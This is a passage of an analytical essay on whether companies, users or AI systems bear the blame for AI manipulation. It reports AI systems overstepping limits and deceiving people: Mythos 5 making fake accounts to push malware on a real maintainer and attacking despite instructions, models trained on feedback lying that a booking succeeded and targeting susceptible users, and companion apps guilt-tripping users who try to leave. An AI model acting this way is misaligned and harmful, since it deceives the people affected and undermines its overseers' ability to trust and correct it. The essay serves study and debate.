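The underlying argument is about language and blame. A sentence like "the chatbot begged her to stay" makes the chatbot seem responsible and leaves out the people who chose to reward long sessions, approved the release, and later looked at the usage figures and changed nothing. The company can then present itself as a surprised bystander, while regulators try to work out the product's motives and never ask for the company's records. Such language is also good advertising, because software with a will of its own sounds more powerful than software that strings words together. Bender complained that the pause letter's more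 alarming questions helped AI companies sell their systems.

The best evidence for blaming companies comes from how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chat logs, between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and the rate rose above half in some of the longest. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, so it is a convenient moment for the app to intervene.

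The researchers then audited six popular apps. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then said they were leaving, for instance with "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics they had identified after reading through the material. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, tempted the user to stay with something they would otherwise miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

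| App | Share of farewells that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is an average that excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31 per cent. The abstract also uses the phrase "real farewells", though a language model wrote the user's half of every conversation. This matters less than it might seem, because the question was how the apps would respond, but a companion app may well reply differently to someone who has confided in it for a year than to a stranger who has sent four messages.

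The audit does not show what any company told or trained its model to do. De Freitas and colleagues infer the motive from the business model, since these apps earn more when people stay longer. Flourish fits the inference, as it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. But it is a single app, and the rates among the other five do not closely follow their business models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Character.ai says its users have created millions of characters, so some of the pleading there may come from a persona that another user wrote.

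An experiment tested whether the tactics work. In it, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. Those who received a neutral goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, roughly 16 times as many (the abstract gives the largest increase as 14-fold). Those who were told "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for only 42 seconds.

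The results make it hard for a company to argue that it was giving people what they wanted. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity kept people talking after the "one more thing" message, and irritation led people to send more messages in every manipulative condition. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued past the goodbye, and three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

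The case against the companies is fairly strong even without a memo ordering the tactic, because they sell the product, profit from the delay, and could run the same audit in an afternoon.

### The user

A company is less clearly the manipulator when its customer already plans to deceive people. OpenAI described two such customers, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October 2026, and said it had banned their accounts.

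The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators seem to have controlled the centre through an invented person, and that their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was original research that these employees had done in good faith.

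ChatGPT played a smaller part in the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns than the headlines implied. The operators used it to forge leaked documents, but Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that they also used it to update their bosses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), this internal reporting was the main use. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to produce campaign material.

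The campaign had some success. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on its scale for influence operations, the first time it had disrupted one at that level, and Antoniuk reported that some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The operators also said that news outlets had picked up their stories, but they were reporting to a superior and had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The Iranian operation used seven fake Western journalists, and nearly 100 articles appeared under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention.

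So the manipulators here were people who used AI as a writing aid. Their most effective methods were old ones: a plausible institution, honest staff who did not know whom they worked for, and editors who did not check a byline. OpenAI is the main source here, and it could see only what the operators typed into its own product. If they also used other companies' models, its report would understate the role of AI. Official denials and published articles also measure only reach, so we don't know whether readers changed their minds.

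### The AI system

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for the third answer, the AI system, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "cognitive superpowers", tasks at which a machine far beyond human ability would excel, including social manipulation. Suppose developers keep such a machine on an isolated computer, where it can do little except exchange messages with them. If the machine pursued a goal they would block, and understood people much better than they understood it, it might talk them into letting it out, recruit helpers, and eventually steer governments. Nobody would have to program it to manipulate people, because manipulation helps with almost any goal that people would block.

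The argument depends on two large assumptions: that the system has a lasting goal of its own and that it is superhumanly persuasive. Later research suggests that behaviour recognisable as manipulation can arise when neither is true.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval. (This is the same Micah Carroll who proposed the four axes.) The process goes roughly like this:

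1. Users talk to the chatbot and give some of its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
2. The developer adjusts the model so that replies like the approved ones become more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. The new version goes back to the users, and the cycle repeats.
3. The model's replies vary at random. Now and then one is a little more indulgent than usual, such as a reply that sympathises with someone's wish to take drugs again, and some users reward it.
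4. The next version is therefore slightly more indulgent on average, and its random variation produces replies that go further still. Users reward those too.
5. If only some users reward indulgence, and something in their messages gives them away, training ties the indulgent replies to that cue. Other users go on receiving sensible advice.

Nobody asks for manipulation at any step, and the process produces it whether or not the model wants anything. It only requires users whose approval doesn't reliably reflect their interests.

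The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. They tested it in four settings. As a therapist, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use in users who said they wanted to indulge. As a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather, because users gave it lower ratings when it admitted the error. In the other two settings, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices and to agree with political views, however extreme. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

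In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible. The model still learned to pick them out and encourage them, while it treated the rest properly. A company that looked at average behaviour would probably see nothing wrong. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and occasionally scored better.

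They also tried two fixes. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the manipulation. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These results have several limitations. The researchers made the susceptible users rather easy to identify by giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people's weaknesses are less obvious, though companion apps do collect a lot of what users confide. The researchers concede that one setting was unrealistic because its users always had a good experience after doing something harmful. The model was also tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse, which seems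 plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

One of their side findings was that when the trained models wrote private reasoning before answering, the reasoning tended to justify whatever training had rewarded. They called this "motivated reasoning", and two years later investigators used the same phrase about a far more capable model that had tried to manipulate a real person.

### The test of July 2026

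The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

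In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the model's protests to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

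It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 meant to deceive a person. In its written reasoning, it treated the maintainer as a character the testers had invented, and tricking a character in an exercise would be unremarkable. To learn whether this was an honest mistake, AISI researchers replayed the run in simulation from just before the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the model's progress notes, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

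After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But when left to carry on with the task, it attacked anyway, and with all 16 clarifications in place it attacked in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays.

The model had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not real. It most often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 such arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded finished tasks so heavily that it also rewarded convenient conclusions. They admit that the evidence is indirect, since they did not have the details of Anthropic's training.

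The incident partly resembles Bostrom's scenario. The model had a goal, a person stood in the way, and it responded with messages and false identities. But the testers gave it the goal, and its persuasion was far from superhuman. An ordinary maintainer and a suspicious member of the public saw through it. The incident is much better evidence that a model may try to manipulate people unprompted than that it would succeed. It also doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. UK AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions of such models have, and it warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions.

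### Can both communities blame the developer?

All three candidates appear in the AISI test. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, AISI used it, and the model produced the messages. AISI's report reflects rather badly on the institute itself. Of the four causes it gives, only the first, that the agent "pursued its goal persistently", is about the model. The other three concern the institute's own choices: a misconfigured task that made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and no explicit instruction against social engineering. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." In AISI's defence, the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

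These answers conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. The model generated the deceptive messages, Anthropic and AISI could have prevented them, and perhaps nobody wanted to deceive a stranger.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two communities. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a developer's decision about what to reward leads to a chatbot that exploits vulnerable users, though nobody intends that result. An ethics researcher can see a company that optimised for approval and should answer for the consequences, while a safety researcher can see a system that learned something its makers did not want. Both can trace the manipulation back to the developer without agreeing on whether the system has a mind.

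Some evidence suggests that developers have the control this would require. In a separate analysis of cheating in cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model cheated sometimes but that the more capable ones did not cheat more, and concluded that training methods substantially shape the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises modelled on the July incident. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, but its GPT-6 Astra did in 32 per cent (though it usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated). If behaviour varies this much between models from the same company, developers have a weak case for saying they could not prevent it. However, the improvement at Anthropic may be partly illusory, because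 the newer models suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, which gave them a reason to behave well.

The fear that talk of AI agency shields companies looks only partly justified here. AISI's incident report is full of such talk, but most of the causes it lists concern AISI itself. Anthropic described its own model's dishonesty in harsher terms than many critics would have used. But both organisations were volunteering information, and neither was defending a lawsuit. The incident report's list also omits Anthropic's training choices, which the October investigators considered but could not examine. "Stochastic Parrots" is concerned with this kind of gap, and I would expect a company facing large damages to make more use of it.

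That gap gives both communities a reason to ask companies to show what they rewarded in training. An ethics researcher needs this information to find out whether a companion app rewards pleading, and a safety researcher needs it to find out why Mythos 5 reasoned its way into an attack.

### Where blaming the developer fails

The reconciliation depends on there being a developer who chose the incentives, can still change them, and had some chance of foreseeing the problem. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, the original developer often can't change the incentives after release. Williams and colleagues, a small group outside Meta, showed this unintentionally when they turned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to behave well, into a manipulator. If a start-up did the same to build a companion app, we could blame the start-up, which would still be a company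 with a product and money. If an anonymous person did it at home, there would be no product to recall or account to close. Blaming Meta for whatever strangers do with its model would come close to opposing open release, which people in both communities disagree about.

When the manipulator is a malicious user, training incentives may have nothing to do with the harm. ChatGPT wrote progress reports for the Russian operators because they asked for them. A better reward signal would not have changed that, since a routine memo to a superior doesn't look manipulative. OpenAI could still watch for suspicious accounts and close them. But that means inspecting customers' conversations, and ethics researchers who worry about surveillance may be reluctant to campaign for more of it.

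Some cases fall between these. In 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw software submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on them. Anthropic has described the attack as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into changing the decision. One party wrote the agent software, another trained the model behind it, and someone presumably set it running, so each can blame the other two.

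A developer may also argue that nobody foresaw what its AI system did. Courts often ask whether a harm was foreseeable before they hold anyone negligent. UK AISI, whose job is to anticipate such conduct, said that the behaviour in July went beyond what it had anticipated. This defence weakens once the behaviour is known, since a developer who trains a similar model in 2027 can hardly claim that fake accounts came as a surprise. Lawmakers could also remove the defence by making companies liable whether or not they foresaw the harm.

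Liability might be enough for many ethics researchers, but not for a safety researcher who takes Bostrom's scenario seriously. It applies after the event, and in that scenario the people who would sue have already lost control. It also depends on someone noticing what happened. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic that the company's monitoring would probably have missed, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

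Whom people blame therefore affects which remedies they propose. Those who blame the company want rules for the product, such as a ban on emotional appeals when a user tries to leave. They also want the company to be liable and to disclose what it rewards. If the user is to blame, the natural remedies are account bans, shared intelligence and prosecution. People who worry about the system want developers to test models for manipulative behaviour before release, hold back those that fail, restrict what models can access, and monitor them while they work.

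Hardly any of these remedies would have helped in more than one of the cases above. A ban on companion apps pleading with users not to leave would have done nothing about the fake journalists or the fake accounts on the software project. Closed networks and live monitoring would probably have stopped Mythos 5, but they would not stop a companion app from pleading with its users, because the app does not break out of anything. Closing accounts works against propagandists only while they use a company's servers.

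A badly drafted law could also hold one party responsible while letting another escape. If it covered only manipulation that a company intended, most of what Williams and colleagues found would be lawful. If it blamed users who misuse a product, companies would write terms of service that define nearly every harm as misuse. A rule that both communities could defend would hold developers responsible for what their training rewards, even if nobody intended the result, and users responsible for what they ask a model to do. That rule would still be hard to enforce against anyone when an unidentified person runs the model on their own computer.

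## Which harms from manipulation count, and how large must they be?

A law that holds developers responsible for the behavior their training rewards must also define which results are bad enough to act on. People object to a companion app that keeps someone awake an extra half hour, to a chatbot that a family blames for a death, and to an AI system that might one day persuade its operators to give up control. People who call all three manipulation may still want very different laws, depending on which harms they count and how large they think a harm must be to justify intervention.

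### Five kinds of harm

Manipulation can wrong people by harming their autonomy, even when it does them no other harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum put the most weight on this harm, and give the example of friends who secretly steer you away from an evening's drinking. It has no minimum size, because the wrong lies in how someone influenced you, not in what you lost. That makes it an awkward legal standard. Regulators could not pursue every advertisement that works by stealth, so in practice they have to use some further damage to decide which cases come first.

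Psychological and financial harms are easier to recognise. They include delusions, self-harm and suicide, as well as money lost to bad advice or needless purchases. Bereaved families, their lawyers and US state attorneys general stress these harms most.

It also matters who bears the harm. A child, or an adult in a mental health crisis, may find it harder to resist pressure and to recover afterwards. Bristow and colleagues observed that AI ethics work prioritizes people who already carry the heaviest burdens. By that standard, a company that halves the number of victims has not solved the problem if all the remaining victims are children, though someone who simply adds up the harm would call it a large success.

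Manipulation can damage public knowledge and democracy without hurting any identifiable person. A forged document that fools a newspaper leaves its readers slightly worse informed, and after enough forgeries they may stop believing genuine documents too. Stix and Maas stress this harm, and it worries people in both communities, including Bender, who welcomed the pause letter's question about propaganda. The harm can occur whether or not chatbots can change votes, which is a question for experiments on political persuasion.

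Safety researchers are most concerned with catastrophe. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine persuades people to release it. In one that Stix and Maas feared, a faction uses AI to lock in its own values permanently. The people whom the system manipulates may lose very little themselves. An operator whom a dangerous system persuades to connect it to the internet has been wronged, but the main harm falls on everyone else.

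### Lawsuits over suicide and delusion

The most serious allegations of present harm are in American lawsuits about chatbots. In an early case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped bring the case, reported that the judge allowed the claims against Google to proceed and refused to drop Character.AI's two founders from the case. The judge thus treated the people and companies behind the chatbot as possibly to blame, without considering what the chatbot itself intended.

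The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. His family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had written of having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). These points don't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death. A chatbot could repeatedly recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation, but someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts might also have died without it.

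Courts have so far dealt mostly with procedure. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, another judge was still approving the lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

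In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, which it expected to join the coordinated proceeding. One is on behalf of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that he had no history of mental illness, and that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

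Their lawyers describe all three cases as manipulation, saying that ChatGPT's design exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it. That description fits Hill, whose grief was an obvious vulnerability, better than it fits Habib, unless wanting to improve oneself counts as a vulnerability. If the complaint is right about Habib, a rule that protected only users with a known mental illness would not have covered him.

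In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued in June. The states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. The states support this charge with claims of manipulation, citing the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and build dependency.

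The states' complaints also mention AI agents that committed computer crimes or deceived the people using them, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The complaints therefore combine a harm that ethics researchers stress with one that safety researchers stress. The attorneys general could do this because a consumer protection claim depends on whether the company misled its customers about safety, so the states don't have to explain whether a flattering chatbot and a rogue agent are the same sort of problem.

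The lawsuits are weak evidence of how common such harm is. ChatGPT has so many users that some of them would have died by suicide even if they had never used it, so counting cases cannot show how many deaths it caused. Plaintiffs' lawyers also rightly choose the most disturbing conversations. The coordinated cases may still produce good evidence if the plaintiffs obtain records of what OpenAI measured and rewarded in training.

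### Evidence on sycophancy and dependence

Unlike lawsuits, experiments can isolate causes, but they study much milder harms. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships. It considers sycophancy broadly, including a model's approval of the user's conduct and self-image as well as its agreement with mistaken claims.

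They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39 per cent of the time. The models did so 47 per cent more often, rounded to 50 in the abstract. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 86 per cent. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that all these writers were in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

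The researchers then tested how such approval affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person in the wrong. In another, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic model or to one more likely to disagree.

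| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined dispute | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller in the experiment where people discussed their own lives, but that experiment is much closer to ordinary use. Talking to the sycophantic model shifted people's view of themselves by about one point on a scale from 1 to 7, and their willingness to make amends by about half a point. This may be partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often. The shift would be manipulation in Tarsney's sense if, on reflection, the participants would have wanted to apologise.

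Participants also preferred the model that flattered them. They rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is some human evidence for the process that Williams and colleagues simulated, in which training on users' approval rewards a model for indulging them. A company that measures only satisfaction would see the more harmful model as the better product.

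The word "dependence" in the study's title overstates one result. It suggests a lasting reliance that people find hard to give up, but Cheng and colleagues asked participants straight after a single session whether they would return. They also did not check whether anyone later apologised. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may flatter users more or less. Because it was randomised, it is still fairly convincing evidence that one short conversation can shift someone's judgement of their own behaviour.

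Personal traits made little difference to these effects, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable or technically naive people. This complicates the focus on unequal harm, because if most people respond to flattery in much the same way, special rules for children would leave out most of those affected. However, the same flattery could harm some people far more than others. A slightly inflated opinion of oneself is a nuisance in a quarrel with a flatmate, but it is dangerous in someone who is losing touch with reality.

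Surveys show how many people are exposed. In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Common Sense Media found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had tried a chatbot or AI companion, and that most children who use chatbots turn to them when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*).

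The young people who used AI as a friend in Gallup's survey also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell why. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or some other circumstance may cause both. For example, the young people without friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, and that isolation might well lead someone both to feel lonely and to talk to a chatbot.

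Other results are less alarming than the lawsuits. About 93 per cent of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries young people with AI companions rated the relationship as middling. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with only 12 per cent of the Poles. Survey averages could still hide a small group in serious trouble, as one would expect if manipulation mostly harms a few people.

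### One in a thousand users, or one engineer

The size of a harm is hard to agree on because a harm can be large in total but small on average. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and pushes one in 1,000 of them into a choice that harms them, such as giving up a medicine or buying something they can't afford. If each of these 100,000 people loses the equivalent of $1,000, the total damage is $100 million. Yet the average loss is $1 per user, and the harm in any single conversation doesn't look severe.

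Suppose another system manipulates just one person, an engineer who controls part of a national power grid, into shutting it down. Ten million people lose $300 each, so the total damage is $3 billion.

| | Chatbot | System that manipulates the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| People manipulated | 100,000 | 1 |
| Total damage | $100 million | $3 billion |
| Damage from the worst single conversation | $1,000 | $3 billion |

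The chatbot is 100,000 times worse than the attack on the grid if we count the people each system harmed by manipulating them, but the attack is 30 times worse if we measure total severity. Neither ranking is a mistake. Counting people treats each manipulated person as having a complaint of their own, while measuring total severity treats manipulation as one cause of damage among many and considers only how much damage it did.

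A regulator could also look at each incident separately and act only when one does more than, say, $500 million of damage. The chatbot would never reach that threshold, even if it harmed 100,000 people every year for 30 years and by then had done as much damage as the blackout. Anyone who writes a harm threshold into a law or a company's safety framework faces this problem.

The chatbot already has victims, but the comparison so far assumes a blackout that may never happen. If the attack on the grid has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, its expected damage is $30 million, which is less than the damage the chatbot causes. The expected damage matches the chatbot's when the chance is one in 30. Two people who both care only about total severity would therefore disagree about priorities if one put the chance at one in ten and the other at one in 1,000. Bristow and colleagues think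 the communities' most basic disagreement is about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and choosing a different test for which harms count will not resolve that disagreement.

Severity has no obvious upper limit either. Longtermists count the people who might live in the distant future, which makes the loss from human extinction so large that even a very small probability of it can outweigh the harm to the chatbot's 100,000 victims. Many ethics researchers distrust this reasoning because it implies that no amount of present harm could outweigh the risk of extinction.

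The average also doesn't show who the chatbot's victims are. If all 100,000 come from a group of one million isolated users, the rate in that group is one in ten. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to exploit the 2 per cent of users who were susceptible, which suggests that training can concentrate harm in this way. An inspector who checked 1,000 users at random would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no victims. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 random users, or about 30 from the isolated group.

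A rule could use both tests, requiring a company to act either when a product harms many people slightly or when a model could help cause a single disaster. This is probably the easiest compromise for the two communities, but it doesn't settle which half of the rule should get more money and staff.

### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The communities would have less to compromise about if the small harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his own and not "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the remark as an example of the separation between the two kinds of concern that it sets out to challenge.

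Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. The "decisive" hypothesis is that an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, causes the catastrophe. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller AI harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to change the climate.

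This argument requires the harms to interact, because minor harms such as annoying chatbots remain minor however many there are. Kasirzadeh describes how disturbances from different AI systems could spread through the economy, politics and the military and make one another worse. For instance, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. As such loops multiply, society loses its ability to correct itself. Past some threshold, a shock that it would once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

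Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

Manipulation comes first. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. AI assistants keep adjusting their influence to how each person responds, and every success makes the next attempt easier. Criminals break into household devices, and people can no longer tell whether a message comes from a friend. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

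Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and people riot. The earlier manipulation is most damaging now, because people who have learned to distrust officials and one another cannot cooperate to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help abroad, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation does not recover.

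In this story manipulation removes society's ability to recover from something else, rather than triggering the catastrophe or taking control of anything. This is useful for finding common ground because it gives people who worry mainly about extinction a reason to care about ordinary propaganda. The argument is much weaker for companion chatbots. Kasirzadeh mentions that the assistants of 2040 also serve as companions, but nothing in the scenario depends on lonely users who stay online too long. Connecting the harm in the lawsuits to a collapse would require a separate argument, perhaps that people who rely on chatbots for friendship stop taking part in public life. There is little evidence for that yet.

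### Objections to the accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can spread around the world, but it is poor evidence that such a crisis would be irreversible, since most economies and supply chains started working again within a few years.

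Critics can also say that the causal links are too complicated to test. Researchers would have to show that AI manipulation lowers trust, that lower trust weakens a society's response to emergencies, and that weaker responses allow crises to spread, while several other harms have the same effects. A path to collapse can also be unlikely even when each step is plausible. If it has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a probability of about 3 per cent. There may be many such paths, but nobody knows how many or how likely each step is.

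Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how societies work and shows regulators what to monitor. This is a reason to investigate the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true. A model with many interacting harms can be made to fit almost any outcome after the event. Kasirzadeh accepts that the work remains to be done, and calls for simulations, early warning signs and better ways to measure how risks combine. Some of the individual links look testable now. For example, researchers could compare how well regions with more or less exposure to AI propaganda cope with floods or epidemics.

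Kasirzadeh adds that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be fair, since nobody can run an experiment on superintelligent machines either. But being as plausible as another untested hypothesis doesn't make the accumulative one likely, and a sceptic like Bender could reject both.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, alongside a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system. These bodies would need to know when the accumulated harm has become dangerous, such as how many manipulated users are too many, but Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of that threshold to later work.

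Even if every causal link were proved, ethics researchers might still object on moral grounds that the hypothesis treats present injustice as important only because of what it leads to. Suppose a chatbot flatters a widower into spending his savings. He has been seriously wronged, but his loss doesn't affect the power grid or anyone's trust in elections, so a programme that ranked harms by their contribution to collapse would put his near the bottom. Mitchell's objection to the pause letter, that some people don't have the privilege of ignoring active harms, would apply to such a programme too.

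Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about how social harms could contribute to extinction, which is compatible with the view that they can also be bad in themselves. The paper notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and it builds MISTER from those that could affect whole systems. That is a sensible way to study existential risk, but funders who used the same filter to decide which harms deserve attention would overlook many of the people the ethics community exists to defend.

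A joint campaign could avoid the problem by not relying on the accumulative hypothesis. In an incompletely theorized agreement, a safety researcher could support a rule against manipulative propaganda because such propaganda might weaken society before a crisis, and an ethics researcher could support the same rule because the propaganda wrongs the people who read it. The widower's case is harder, because the hypothesis gives the safety researcher no particular reason to care about it. The safety researcher would have to act out of ordinary concern for the widower, or out of concern that the same training incentives might one day produce something worse.

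## What do current rules on AI manipulation regulate?

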